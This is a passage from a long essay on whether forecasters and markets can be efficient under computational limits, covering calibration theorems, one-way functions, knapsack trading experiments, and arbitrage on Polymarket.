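To exploit a losing sequence, an observer normally has to run the forecaster's program. Publishing the forecasts removes that obstacle. Suppose someone turns on a lamp at noon each day if a machine's published probability that the lamp will be turned on is below 50%, and leaves it off otherwise. Anyone who reads the forecast can buy a $1 bet on the lamp at the machine's price when that price is below 50 cents, and sell the bet otherwise. This earns at least 50 cents a day and requires only comparing two numbers. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) uses the same rule as the lamp example.

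The outcome doesn't have to be certain. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) imagines weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast chance of rain is 50% or lower, the true chance is 50 percentage points higher. Otherwise, it is 100% minus the forecast. No forecast is ever correct. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. Belot notes that forecasters can't even be sure of passing a much weaker test, which only requires forecasts of at least 50% to be right on average, and likewise those below 50%.

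These examples depend on a sudden jump at 50%, but many real events respond to forecasts more gradually. For example, if the chance of a bank run is 20% plus half the published forecast, the machine can publish a forecast of 40% and be right. Self-reference prevents a correct forecast only when no forecast would be correct once published, or when finding one takes too much computing.

### What randomizing can fix

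A deterministic forecaster can't guarantee calibration, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a randomized one can. When the forecaster randomizes, an adversary has to choose the outcome before seeing which forecast is drawn.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof that a forecaster who randomizes can be nearly calibrated whatever Nature does. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature over a fixed number of days, with forecasts limited to, say, multiples of 10%. If Nature had to reveal its randomized plan first, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it, and end up nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter which side reveals its randomized plan first, so the forecaster must have one that works against anything Nature does. For a ten-day game, the forecaster would have to choose among 11¹⁰²³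 plans, but later researchers found much simpler methods.

Calibration is a low standard, though. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters on a sequence in which rain and dry days alternate. One is always right, and the other always says 50%, yet both are perfectly calibrated. Anyone who notices the pattern can profit from the second forecaster.

A stricter test checks parts of the sequence separately, such as the even-numbered days. Foster and Vohra describe a method that passes this test for any list of rules for choosing days, even an infinite list. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and no program can list exactly the rules that always give an answer. A bounded forecaster can pass the test for only some of these rules, as in multicalibration.

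Randomizing doesn't improve the machine's accuracy on a losing sequence either. An opponent who can calculate the machine's average forecast picks an outcome with a forecast probability of 50% or less each day, so the expected log loss is still at least one bit a day.

Foster and Hart propose an alternative test that pools days with nearly equal forecasts before comparing them with the outcomes. For instance, the machine could alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%, and the prankster would turn on the lamp every second day, in line with the pooled forecast. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic method passes this test against every opponent, even one who reads the forecasts first. But a trader who reads the second decimal place still makes about 50 cents a day, because the guarantee covers only traders whose orders change gradually with the forecast.

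Calibration may also take too much computing when an outcome has many possible values. Hazan and Kakade (2012) proved in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that a fast method for weak calibration, a closely related standard, could also be used to find approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player of a game can gain much by switching strategies. Such a method would make every problem in the class PPAD easy to solve, which they considered unlikely.

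### Questions that take more time

Whoever creates a losing sequence has to run the forecaster, and so uses a little more computing time than the forecaster does. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which states more generally that, with enough extra time, computers can solve yes-or-no problems that they can't solve with less.

For example, we can ask whether a program answers "no" within n² steps when its input is its own text, where n is the length of that text. We can find out by running the program for n² steps, which takes fewer than n⁴ steps for long programs, even with the overhead of simulating them. But no program can always answer this question correctly within n² steps. If some program Q did, then given its own text, Q would have to answer "yes" if it answers "no", and "no" if it answers "yes", which is impossible. More careful proofs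 reduce the extra time needed to little more than a logarithmic factor.

The theorem doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. It also applies to some natural problems. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that working out who wins from a given position takes exponential time in chess generalized to an n × n board.

These are worst-case results, so a fast program could still be right nearly always. But we can construct a sequence that a chosen group of fast programs can't predict even on average. Suppose 1,000 betting programs each start with $1 and have one second a day to bet, at even odds, on whether the next digit will be 0 or 1. Each day, we choose the digit that keeps their combined wealth from rising. Their combined wealth never exceeds $1,000, so no single program's wealth can either. If one of the programs is a forecaster whose bets match its forecasts, its total log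 loss can never be more than about 10 bits lower than that of always answering 50%.

But someone who knows the rule and has kept track of the programs' wealth can run all 1,000 programs in turn, work out the next digit in about 17 minutes, and double her money every day. A machine that ran for the same 17 minutes could also work out the digit, so only people who use more computation on the question than the machine does have an advantage.

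### A secret that is cheap to make

One-way functions can give an edge to someone who does much less computation. The number 8051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97. Multiplying them on paper takes a minute, but recovering them by dividing 8051 by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the tens digit of the smaller factor is even. The digit is 8, so the contract pays, and any computer can work this out.

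If 83 and 97 are replaced with two random 309-digit primes, a laptop can find and multiply them within seconds, because about one in 700 numbers of that length is prime and fast tests can recognize primes. Trying every possible smaller factor of the product would take over 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Better methods exist, but factoring products of this size was still out of reach of conventional computers in late 2026. The product's last digits fit an even and an odd tens digit equally well, so the machine can only assign each a probability of about 50%, although the person who multiplied the primes knows the digit.

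If the machine answers with probability q, its expected log loss is

−½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q)

If a machine can do no better than chance on a yes-or-no question about a number, its expected log loss is one bit when it forecasts 50%, 1.03 bits at 60% and 3.3 bits at 99%, so 50% is its best forecast. The person who built the number knows the answer, so her loss is zero. If she prepares 20 such numbers and bets all her money at even odds on each, she turns $1 into $1,048,576.

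However, the hardness of factoring doesn't prove that the tens digit is unpredictable, because some method might guess that digit well without finding the whole factor. In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a type of question that avoids this problem. It asks whether a random selection of the factor's binary digits contains an even number of 1s. For example, 83 is 1010011 in binary. If the first, third and sixth digits are selected, the answer is no, because all three are 1s. Goldreich and Levin proved that any fast method that answers such questions noticeably better than guessing would lead to a fast method for finding the whole factor.

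One-way functions also make it possible to stretch a short random key into a long pseudorandom sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Predicting the next bit with noticeably better than 50% accuracy would be such a test, so no fast forecaster can do it. Suppose a 256-bit key generates a million-bit sequence. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys and keep its total log loss to at most 256 bits. A fast forecaster's log loss would be about a million bits, and that of someone who holds the key would be zero.

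Such secrets would be impossible without one-way functions. In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Levin showed that, in that case, a fast method could, roughly speaking, extrapolate any sequence generated by a fast random process almost as well as a forecaster with unlimited computing power.

### Whether a trapdoor is private information

Someone with unlimited computing power could find the factors of the builder's number, but couldn't identify a playing card that the builder had put face down on a table. By this test, the factors are public information and her advantage is computational. A machine that prices the contract at 50 cents is therefore not efficient with respect to public information, and if factoring is hard, no machine with feasible computing power can achieve that efficiency.

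The machine's builder knows the factors because she chose the primes before multiplying them, not because she solved a hard problem. She can sell that knowledge or have it stolen, like any inside information. If we count the factors as private information, like a CDO seller's knowledge of which assets are lemons, the machine's price can still be efficient with respect to everything anyone could feasibly learn from the public record.

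I find the second reading more useful for trading, but it makes the status of the factors depend on how someone obtained them. Suppose a stranger finds the same primes after a year of work on an enormous computer. She now knows what the builder knows, but she learned it by researching a public number.

Yudkowsky's definition avoids the problem, because the machine isn't efficient relative to either of them, however they learned the factors.

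### Three claims about efficiency

The claim that a machine is efficient could mean several things:

| Claim | Can it be true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its forecasts are always right | No | Some events are random, and every program has a losing sequence |
| No observer can predict its errors on any question | Not if it publishes a forecast on every question | Anyone can beat it on some questions about its own forecasts |
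| A given person can't predict its errors on given questions | Yes | Questions that are hard for the machine are usually hard for her too |

Chess shows the difference between playing perfectly and being efficient relative to an observer. Perfect play on large boards takes exponential time, and a stronger program can beat a weaker one. But Arbital argues that an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because the player won't be able to recognize any of its mistakes. Arbital calls efficiency in choosing actions instrumental efficiency. An agent has it relative to an observer if, by its own goals, it always does at least as well as it would with the best strategy the observer can think of.

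Computational hardness by itself gives a person no advantage over a machine. If neither can factor a number, neither can do better than 50%.

### Where a person could still have an edge

The results so far suggest that a person could beat a superhuman machine on some question by knowing a trapdoor, using more computing power on that question, betting on the machine's own forecast, or being lucky.

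Lucky profits are consistent with market efficiency, because no one can predict them. If a million people guess the results of 20 coin tosses, about one of them will get all 20 right, but she'll have no advantage on the next toss.

An agent can plausibly have a computing advantage over a much faster machine by working on a single question. Suppose the machine performs 10¹⁸ steps a second but has to answer a billion questions every second, which leaves a billion steps for each. In a week, a laptop that performs 10 billion steps a second can run 6 × 10¹⁵ steps on one question, about six million times as many.

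The list of four leaves out several other advantages:

- **Ordinary private information.** She may know what her company will announce tomorrow. No amount of computing would reliably tell the machine.
- **Control over the outcome.** She may decide the outcome herself, with or without seeing the machine's forecast.
- **A better method.** Her training, or evolution, may have given her a good way of answering the question. This resembles an advantage in computing, since someone has already done the search. A machine could find the method by trying every program, but that could take far too long.
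- **A machine that doesn't use what it knows.** Its makers may have trained it to give cautious answers, for example, which makes its errors easy to predict. The proof in Arbital's comments assumes that the machine corrects every bias it knows about.

I can't prove that even the longer list is complete. Suppose the machine has all her information and enough time to run her method, and its forecast doesn't affect the outcome. She could still win if the machine never tried her method, because it may have time to run any one method but not all of them.

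But most of these advantages disappear if the machine sees her forecasts before making its own. Sterkenburg's bound for averages of programs also applies to averages of people. A machine that starts by giving equal weight to 1,000 people, and updates the weights according to their results, will never fall more than about 10 bits behind the best of them, even if one of them has a trapdoor. To keep her advantage, she has to hide her forecasts until the machine has committed to a price.

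### Efficiency for practical purposes

The best argument for calling a superhuman agent efficient is that the exceptions are easy to recognize. They are questions that someone built around a secret and questions whose outcome reverses the forecast. Ordinary questions, such as how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, are rarely of either kind. A person who wants to correct the agent's estimate of such a quantity should be able to name something she has that the agent lacks. If she can't, she should probably accept the estimate, even though it may be wrong and a better computer might improve it.

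A strong argument against dismissing these exceptions as unlikely is that people create them when it is profitable. Anyone with a laptop can generate unlimited factoring contracts, and prices matter most in business, where managers and sellers have inside information. Carnap could dismiss Putnam's patterns because nature was unlikely to produce them, but a dishonest seller has a reason to produce such patterns deliberately.

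A good record isn't proof of efficiency either. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a finite number of days and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can also pass any such test with high probability by randomizing, but doing so may require enormous computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test in which the outcomes spell out a number followed by a list of its possible factors. The test fails any forecaster who doesn't give a high probability to the correct lists when they occur, so an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring.

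People also dispute how much depends on the label. One reader commented on Arbital's article that few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency, since a system can be dangerous or valuable without being better than humans in every way. Someone replied that the idea is a short answer to people who expect a powerful AI to overlook a strategy they can see themselves, but conceded that it is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs.

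I think the label is reasonable for a stated group of people and a stated kind of question, as long as the machine can decline to bet. A machine that must quote everyone a price on everything will lose money to people who build factoring contracts, however intelligent it is. A machine can protect itself by refusing such contracts or by charging enough on other trades to cover the losses, as human dealers do when they suspect that some customers know more than they do.

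## Laboratory markets in which the value is hard to compute

The theorems about bounded agents don't show what people do when everyone has the same facts and the only difficulty is computing what a security is worth. Economists can test this in a laboratory, where they choose the problem and know the answer. Peter Bossaerts, Carsten Murawski and their co-authors have done so in a series of experiments based on the knapsack problem.

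### A security for every item

Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2018), in *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity*, recruited 78 students at the University of Melbourne for four sessions of 18 or 20 people. Each session had five rounds, each with a different knapsack problem of 10 to 12 items. All the students saw the weight limit and every item's value and weight. They traded securities, one for each item, that paid $1 if the item belonged to the best possible selection and nothing otherwise. For example, the trader with $50,000 and six blocks of shares to choose from does best with B and C, so the securities on B and C would pay $1 each and the other four would pay nothing.

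The students traded for up to 15 minutes a round through an electronic order book like those of most stock exchanges. Each started a round with 25 Australian dollars and 12 shares, concentrated in a few securities to encourage trade. Nobody could sell shares they didn't own. Students earned the payments on the shares they held at the end, plus or minus any change in their cash. They also got $2 a round for submitting a solution, whether or not it was right, so they could profit from finding the right one only by trading. A program let them try out selections and recorded every move, but it didn't show whether a selection was the best.

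### What makes a knapsack problem hard for people

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) had already studied the same task without a market. Twenty people tried eight problems twice each, with four minutes per attempt, and found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts, compared with about 10% for random search. Their selections were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, so most of the failed attempts came close to the best value.

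Participants usually started with the items that had the most value per unit of weight, then swapped items to look for improvements. They rarely reconsidered items they had put in early. The average participant looked at 3.6% of the possible selections, but all twenty together covered 42.1%. Of those who found the best selection on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second, which suggests that many hadn't known they were right.

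The main measure of difficulty in the experiments, Sahni-k, is based on the shortcut of taking the items with the best ratio of value to weight first. Sahni-k is the smallest number of items that someone has to choose correctly before the shortcut completes the best selection. With the six blocks of shares, the shortcut alone wrongly picks A and D, but a trader who starts with B and then follows the shortcut will add C, so that problem has a Sahni-k of 1. Because the right starting items aren't known in advance, an algorithm has to try every set of k items. With 12 items, there are 12 sets for k = 1 and 495 for k = 4.

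Murawski and Bossaerts found that people succeeded less often when Sahni-k was higher. They also did worse when there were more possible selections, and when values and weights were closely correlated, which makes value-to-weight ratios hard to rank. The study used only eight problems, too few to separate the effect of Sahni-k from that of the correlation. Also, one can calculate Sahni-k only after solving the problem.

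Another measure of difficulty depends on a target value. A selection of items that reaches the target almost always exists when the target is low and almost never exists when it is very high. According to the University of Melbourne's *Phase transitions in the knapsack problem*, computing time and human effort both peak near the boundary between these two cases.

### What the prices revealed

To find out what solution the market prices implied, Bossaerts and colleagues treated each security's last price as the probability that its item belonged in the knapsack. They drew items at random according to these probabilities until the knapsack was full, and counted the share of items that were correctly in or out. The averages over 10,000 draws were:

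| Sahni-k of the problem | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the market prices | 78% | 68% | 64% | 57% | 52% |

The prices never gave the full solution, although at least one participant always found it. In one round, a security that turned out to be worthless traded between 25 and 95 cents and finished at 60 cents.

Participants' solutions scored higher on average than the market prices on all five problems, and the difference was statistically significant on three. But the scoring method puts the market at a disadvantage, because the market's score is an average over random draws in proportion to the prices, while each participant is scored on a single considered answer. If the securities on blocks B and C last traded at 80 cents and the other four at 20 cents, anyone who looked at the prices would choose B and C, yet the random draws would produce that pair less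 than 40% of the time. The decline from easy to hard problems is therefore better evidence than the gap between the market and the participants.

Participants who found the solution earned $8.21 in that round on average, compared with $5.11 for the others, and the top earner was always someone who had found it. Getting an extra 10% of the items right was associated with earning about 70 cents more per round. The title of a related working paper, *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis Does Not Hold* (2017), is true if prices have to reflect everything the public facts imply. It is less clearly true under Jensen's definition, which subtracts costs, because the extra $3 may only be fair pay for a quarter of an hour of hard thinking.

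The market's score fell by about six percentage points for each step in Sahni-k. The share of participants who found the solution also fell, from 60.3% on the easiest problem to 6.4% on the hardest. The market's score had no detectable relation to the number of ways to fill the knapsack, which ranged up to about 400. But the experiment had only five problems, and a server failure erased one round of trading, leaving 19 sets of prices. Since larger search spaces did make the task harder for individuals in 2016, the lack of an effect on prices may be due to the particular problems the researchers chose.

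Finally, participants seemed to learn from the market. When they had put a wrong item into the knapsack within the first two minutes, they were more likely to take it out if its security was cheap. A 10% lower price went with an 11% higher probability of removal. Bossaerts and colleagues report that heavy trading strengthened this effect, but the positive coefficient they give for price and volume combined would normally mean that heavy trading weakened it. Some of the effect may not come from learning from prices. If an item is easy to recognize as wrong, people will sell its security and remove the item even if they never look at the price.

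### Arbitrage and methodical search

Bossaerts and colleagues explain the poor prices by a conflict between how people search and how prices can move. They give an example with a weight limit of 2 and three items:

| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The shortcut takes item 1 first, because it has the best ratio, and then has room only for item 3, for a total of 3. If item 1 were unavailable, the shortcut would take item 2 and get 3.5. Someone who relied on it would therefore prefer fewer options, which breaks a basic rule of rational choice. If market prices behaved like this, other traders could profit without risk. Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that prices have to change as if someone with consistent beliefs were updating them by Bayes' rule, and they model that person as trying selections at random.

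Random trials work badly on knapsack problems. In one problem with 82 ways to fill the knapsack, it takes about 245 random tries to have a 95% chance of finding the best one. (The paper gives about 400, but that many tries would give a chance of over 99%.) Listing all 82 would be quicker and certain to find it.

The weak assumption is that a trader with consistent beliefs has to search at random. Coherent prices leave no arbitrage, however traders arrived at the probabilities behind them. A trader could start out unsure, list all 82 selections, and then put all her probability on the winner without ever offering anyone a riskless profit.

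A simpler explanation is that the people who found the solution didn't trust it. They would have had to rule out every other selection to be sure that theirs was the best. They had enough money to move prices, since $25 buys 50 shares at 50 cents and no session had more than 240 shares in total. But the ban on selling borrowed shares made it harder to push down the price of a worthless security.

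### When traders hold different facts

In most earlier experiments on market efficiency, traders lacked facts rather than computing power. In a design by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder (1988), a security's payment depended on which of three outcomes, X, Y or Z, had occurred. If it was X, half the traders learned that it wasn't Y and the other half that it wasn't Z. Nobody was told the outcome, but anyone who inferred the other group's fact from the trading would know it at once. Plott and Sunder found that prices could reveal the outcome in two versions of this market.

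Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated both versions with four times as much data and replicated neither result. In one version, each outcome had its own security, but it paid different traders different amounts. In the other, a single security paid everyone the same. When they combined the two helpful features, a security for each outcome and equal payments for everyone, prices came closer to the fully informed value than to either of two rival predictions in all eight sessions.

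The knapsack market also had a separate security for each item, and each security paid the same amount to every holder. These conditions had produced good prices in markets where the facts were dispersed among traders, but the knapsack market's prices were poor. However, the traders in the earlier markets had more practice. In one of those markets, a security worth 525 sold for an average of 230 in the first round and 510 in the twelfth. The knapsack traders had only five rounds, each with a new problem.

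Errors in estimating a quantity also tend to cancel out, while errors in solving a knapsack problem may not. If a security pays $1 or nothing and each of 30 independent signals about it is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With the six blocks of shares, by contrast, A and D together gain over 98% of the maximum, but a trader who thought they were the best choice would misjudge four of the six securities. Fattinger, in *Trading Complex Risks*, studied securities whose possible payments followed a complicated distribution. The complexity made individual decisions erratic, but market outcomes still agreed with his theory.

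Fewer securities may therefore work better when the problem is a knapsack. In *Computational Complexity and Asset Pricing*, Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2019) replaced the full set with one carefully chosen security per problem. Prices became much more accurate, and knowledge of the solution spread further. *Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design* (2024) reports the same contrast from three experiments. In 2018, the researchers had intuitively expected more securities to work better, because many different selections can have the same total value.

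Someone still has to choose the right security. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) considers a related task for markets in which facts are spread among traders. Picking the fewest securities from a fixed list that will make prices reveal the answer is NP-hard, even for a designer who knows what kind of information each trader has.

### Markets against patents

Even inaccurate prices might help people solve a problem. Meloso, Copic and Bossaerts (*Promoting Intellectual Discovery*, *Science*, 2009) tested this by comparing a market with a patent-like prize. They reasoned that many inventions combine known components in new ways, much like the best selection for a knapsack. An inventor who discovered that volcanic ash improves concrete could earn money without a patent by investing in ash before announcing the discovery.

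Under the prize system, the first person to solve a knapsack problem received $66 and everyone else received nothing. When someone won, the experimenters announced it immediately but did not reveal the solution. Under the market system, everyone started with five shares in each item, and the shares in the correct items paid out about $66 in total. Participants had 7 minutes under the prize system. They had 14 minutes under the market system because they also had to trade.

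27% of participants reported the correct solution with the market and 17% with the prize. But when the experimenters doubled the time for the prize and delayed the announcement until the end, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The original result may show only that people do better when they have more time and don't hear that they have already lost. *Executing Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Meloso, Bossaerts and Copic, 2006) had concluded that the two systems worked equally well, which fits the evidence better.

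That would still be notable, since the market didn't pay anyone directly for a correct solution. But it may not carry over to real inventions. The experimenters guaranteed $1 for every share in a correct item, whereas inventing a product made from cheap and plentiful materials would hardly affect the prices of those materials.

### Prices that make the choice harder

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how hard the problem was. *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods* (Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether trading by itself can make buyers' choices hard. The experiment had ten sessions with a total of 180 participants, a quarter of whom were sellers in any round. There were three goods, with two units of each for every three buyers.

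In one version, each buyer had £3.20, earned £1.20, £2.40 and £3.00 respectively for the first unit of each of the three goods, and kept any unspent cash. Standard theory predicts prices of £0.10, £1.30 and £1.90. At these prices, a buyer gains £1.10 on each good and can afford any two, but not all three, which would cost £3.30. All three pairs are equally attractive, so buyers can split among them in whatever way matches the supply.

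Instead, prices settled at levels where one pair was best but, by the target-value measure, hard to identify. Different buyers ended up with pairs of different value. Bossaerts and colleagues argue that this difficulty is how the market balances supply and demand. If the best pair were easy to find, everyone would want the same two goods, but when the choice is hard, some people stop searching early and settle for another pair. The same pattern appeared when buyers had less cash and the standard equilibrium didn't exist.

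With three goods, however, a buyer has only eight combinations to compare. Rounds lasted three minutes and prices kept moving, so some buyers may have ended up with a worse pair because the goods they wanted had become too expensive, rather than because they gave up on a calculation.

### Small problems and short sessions

A laptop could have solved any of the knapsack problems in these markets almost instantly, because 12 items allow only 4,096 selections. The experiments therefore can't test the theorems about NP-hardness, which concern how computing time grows as problems get larger. They show that prices can be inaccurate when a problem strains the traders' memory and patience. Several students with laptops could have computed the value of every security, and competition among them would probably have driven the prices close to $0 or $1.

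To test problems that computers can't solve either, the experimenters would have to start with a solution and build the problem around it, as the seller of a factoring contract does. Otherwise, they wouldn't know which securities to pay out on.

The short sessions and small stakes may be more serious limits than the use of students as traders. Choo et al. note that market experiments have given similar results with students and businesspeople. But a fund that expected to earn millions from a better solution could spend months on it and hire programmers, which no participant could do in 15 minutes.

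In other ways, real valuation is harder. Bossaerts and colleagues give the example of a company whose value depends on which departments it should spin off and which firms it should buy. Investors don't get a complete list of the options with their values and weights. A laboratory participant who found the best selection received the money at the end of the round, but an investor who works out the best structure for a company may earn nothing if its managers never adopt it.

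## Mispricing in real markets and inconsistency in AI forecasts

In the laboratory markets, the experimenters knew the right answer. In real markets, a price that looks wrong may reflect a hard computation, but it may also reflect missing data, trading costs or carelessness. If computation is the obstacle, errors should be much more common where finding the right price takes a long search than where simple arithmetic would expose them.

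### Momentum and the growth of price data

Maymin tested his theorem on stock returns. He expected profitable patterns to become harder to find as the price record grew, which would leave more of them unexploited. His test case was momentum, a strategy that Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman described in 1993. Each month, it ranks all stocks by their return over the past six months, buys the top tenth, sells the bottom tenth short, and holds both for six months. Maymin wanted a pattern that traders hadn't already known about, which in his view ruled out buying cheap stocks. For the same reason, he used only results from the 1993 paper:

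| Period | Return | Data points by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1927–1940 | −6.56% | 125,000 |
| 1941–1965 | 3.65% | 459,000 |
| 1965–1989 | 5.10% | 1,753,000 |

The returns rise with the amount of data, as Maymin predicted. But three numbers in random order have a one-in-six chance of being in ascending order, and many other things grew over those six decades, including computing power, as Maymin acknowledged. He also predicted that momentum would earn higher returns after December 1972, when the addition of Nasdaq stocks more than doubled the number of stocks in the database. The table can't test this, because its last period begins in 1965, before those stocks were added.

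The first row is a problem for Maymin's reading. He describes it as showing no abnormal returns, but a trader who reversed the strategy, buying the losers and selling the winners, would have gained 6.56% before costs, more than momentum earned in either later period. If momentum's loss reflects a real pattern, the largest unexploited profit came when there was the least data. If the loss was due to chance, chance may also explain part of the later gains.

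Momentum is also easy to compute. A computer can rank several thousand stocks in an instant, and there are only 144 combinations of ranking and holding periods from one to twelve months to test. If traders overlooked momentum before 1993, NP-hardness wasn't the reason. They may not have thought of it, or they may have considered the returns a fair reward for risk.

### Patterns that appear only in hindsight

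The list of anomalies could grow even if investors had all the computing power they needed. In *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data*, Martin and Nagel (2021) model investors who make the best possible use of their information, and anomalies still appear. In the model, the cash flows of N assets depend on J firm characteristics, but nobody knows how much each characteristic matters. Investors estimate the J coefficients with Bayesian methods that pull the estimates towards zero, or set many of them to exactly zero, and then use the estimates to price the assets.

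Suppose that heavy debt lowers a firm's cash flow by $2 a share, but the data so far support an estimate of only $1. Shares in indebted firms will be too expensive, and their returns will be lower than investors expected. An economist who later studies the full record will find that debt predicted low returns. The investors couldn't have known that their estimate was too low, because on the evidence they had, it was just as plausible that it was too high.

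With 1,000 firms and five characteristics, each round of data covers 200 firms per coefficient, so such errors soon shrink. With 500 characteristics, it covers only two firms per coefficient, and many estimates will be far from the true values. Martin and Nagel find that when the number of characteristics is comparable to the number of firms, standard tests on past data very often reject market efficiency, even though the investors made no mistakes. A "factor zoo", a long list of characteristics that seem to predict returns, appears even if no researcher has searched the data for significant results. Tests on data from outside the period in which a pattern was found remain economically meaningful.

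Ridge regression, one of the model's estimation methods, only requires solving a set of linear equations, which takes polynomial time. Both this model and Maymin's theory can explain why more data brings more anomalies. However, a pattern that traders missed for lack of computing power should stay profitable until someone finds it, whereas one that exists only in hindsight should stop being profitable as soon as the sample ends. Maymin cites research showing that anomalies tend to weaken after publication, which fits both explanations because traders may have exploited the pattern or it may never have been exploitable. Returns between the end of the original sample and the publication date would be more informative. Even if the pattern stayed profitable during that period, the profits could be a reward for risk.

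### Defaults on complex mortgage securities

In structured finance, deals that were harder to understand performed worse. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, studied mortgage-backed securities and measured each deal's complexity using its prospectus supplement, the document that describes the deal to investors. Among securities with the top AAA rating, an increase of one standard deviation in complexity was associated with 18% more defaults. If 10 in every 100 securities of average complexity defaulted, about 12 in 100 of those one standard deviation more complex would.

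The more complex securities earned lower returns, but they hadn't offered higher yields, which suggests that investors didn't consider them riskier. In an earlier version of the paper, Valkanov and Ghent (2014) also reported that rating agencies were more lenient with complex deals, and concluded that issuers used complexity to help sell the securities. The published version says more cautiously that the results are consistent with complexity hiding the securities' quality.

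This is good evidence that buyers made costly errors about complicated products, but weak evidence for the kind of tampering that Arora and colleagues proved could escape detection. In their model, tampered derivatives look just like untampered ones. Here, the warning sign was in the prospectus, and a buyer who distrusted complexity could have demanded a higher yield with hardly any computing. A complicated legal document is also different from a hard computational problem.

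The defaults also don't show what the sellers intended. Issuers may have chosen complexity to hide bad loans, or weak loans may have needed more elaborate structures to get an AAA rating. Default rates for individual deals aren't enough to detect tampering. A researcher would need to know which classes of loans went into each of a bank's deals, and then test whether the bad classes ended up together more often than they would by chance.

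### Arbitrage on a betting exchange

Betting exchanges offer a cleaner test because an arbitrage is a pricing error under any model of risk. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, sells YES and NO shares in future events. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,218 such events in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About half of the events stood alone. The rest belonged to 1,578 markets that each listed several possible outcomes, exactly one of which would happen, such as the possible winners of an election.

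Finding an arbitrage within a market takes only addition, because the YES prices of all the outcomes should add up to $1. Finding logical links between markets takes more work. Saguillo and colleagues sorted the markets into seven topics by the similarity of their wording and compared only pairs with the same topic and closing date. They reduced each large market to its four most heavily traded outcomes plus "any other". A language model then listed the possible combinations of outcomes for each pair. If the list was shorter than it would be for unrelated markets, the two markets were linked.

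There were 305 political markets on the day of the 2024 US election, which form 46,360 pairs. The language model classified 1,576 pairs as linked, and a program found that 374 of those appeared to allow arbitrage. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 13. Many of the rejected pairs had a looser connection, such as a swing state and the presidency, or were included because the model had confused different elections.

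They then went through the trading records to estimate how much money traders had made:

| Relation between the bets | Estimated profit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on one event | $10.6 million | 27% |
| All the outcomes of one market | $29.0 million | 73% |
| Outcomes of two linked markets | about $95,000 | 0.2% |

Nearly all the profit came from errors that anyone could find by adding up a few prices. However, the search probably missed many links between markets. The language model gave no usable answer for about a tenth of the election pairs. The method also never compared markets with different closing dates, although a bet that something will happen by March can't be worth more than a bet that it will happen by June.

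### How much of the profit was riskless

Most of the $40 million may not have been arbitrage in the strict sense. Saguillo and colleagues grouped trades that one account made within 950 blockchain blocks, or about half an hour. Suppose a trader buys YES at 45 cents, the price moves, and 20 minutes later she buys NO at 40 cents. She is now guaranteed a 15-cent profit, but her first purchase was a gamble. They also counted trades that left out unlikely outcomes, which exposes traders to a small risk of a large loss.

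Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter rules. They counted a trade only if the trader assembled a complete set of outcomes within ten minutes, or used the exchange's conversion tool on shares acquired about ten seconds earlier. Their estimate for the same year was $291,424, about 1% of the earlier estimate for markets with several outcomes.

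They left out arbitrage between YES and NO on a single event. Polymarket keeps one order book for both, so an offer to buy YES at 40 cents automatically appears as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents. In a week of data from May 2026, with 308 million messages, the two sides matched except for 20 isolated glitches in the data feed.

The conversion tool also provides a natural comparison between two errors that are equally easy to compute. Suppose an election has three candidates. NO shares in all three will pay $2, because two candidates must lose. If the three shares cost $1.95, a trader can buy them and immediately convert them into $2. YES shares in all three will pay $1. If they cost 95 cents, the trader would also gain 5 cents, but the tool doesn't work in this direction, so she has to wait for the election result.

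In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing on the YES side and only 36 on the NO side. Spotting either kind takes the same arithmetic, so computational difficulty can't explain the gap. It probably exists because correcting a YES price ties up money until the event is over.

Competition has also made the tool less profitable to use. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026.

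### Links that no order book enforces

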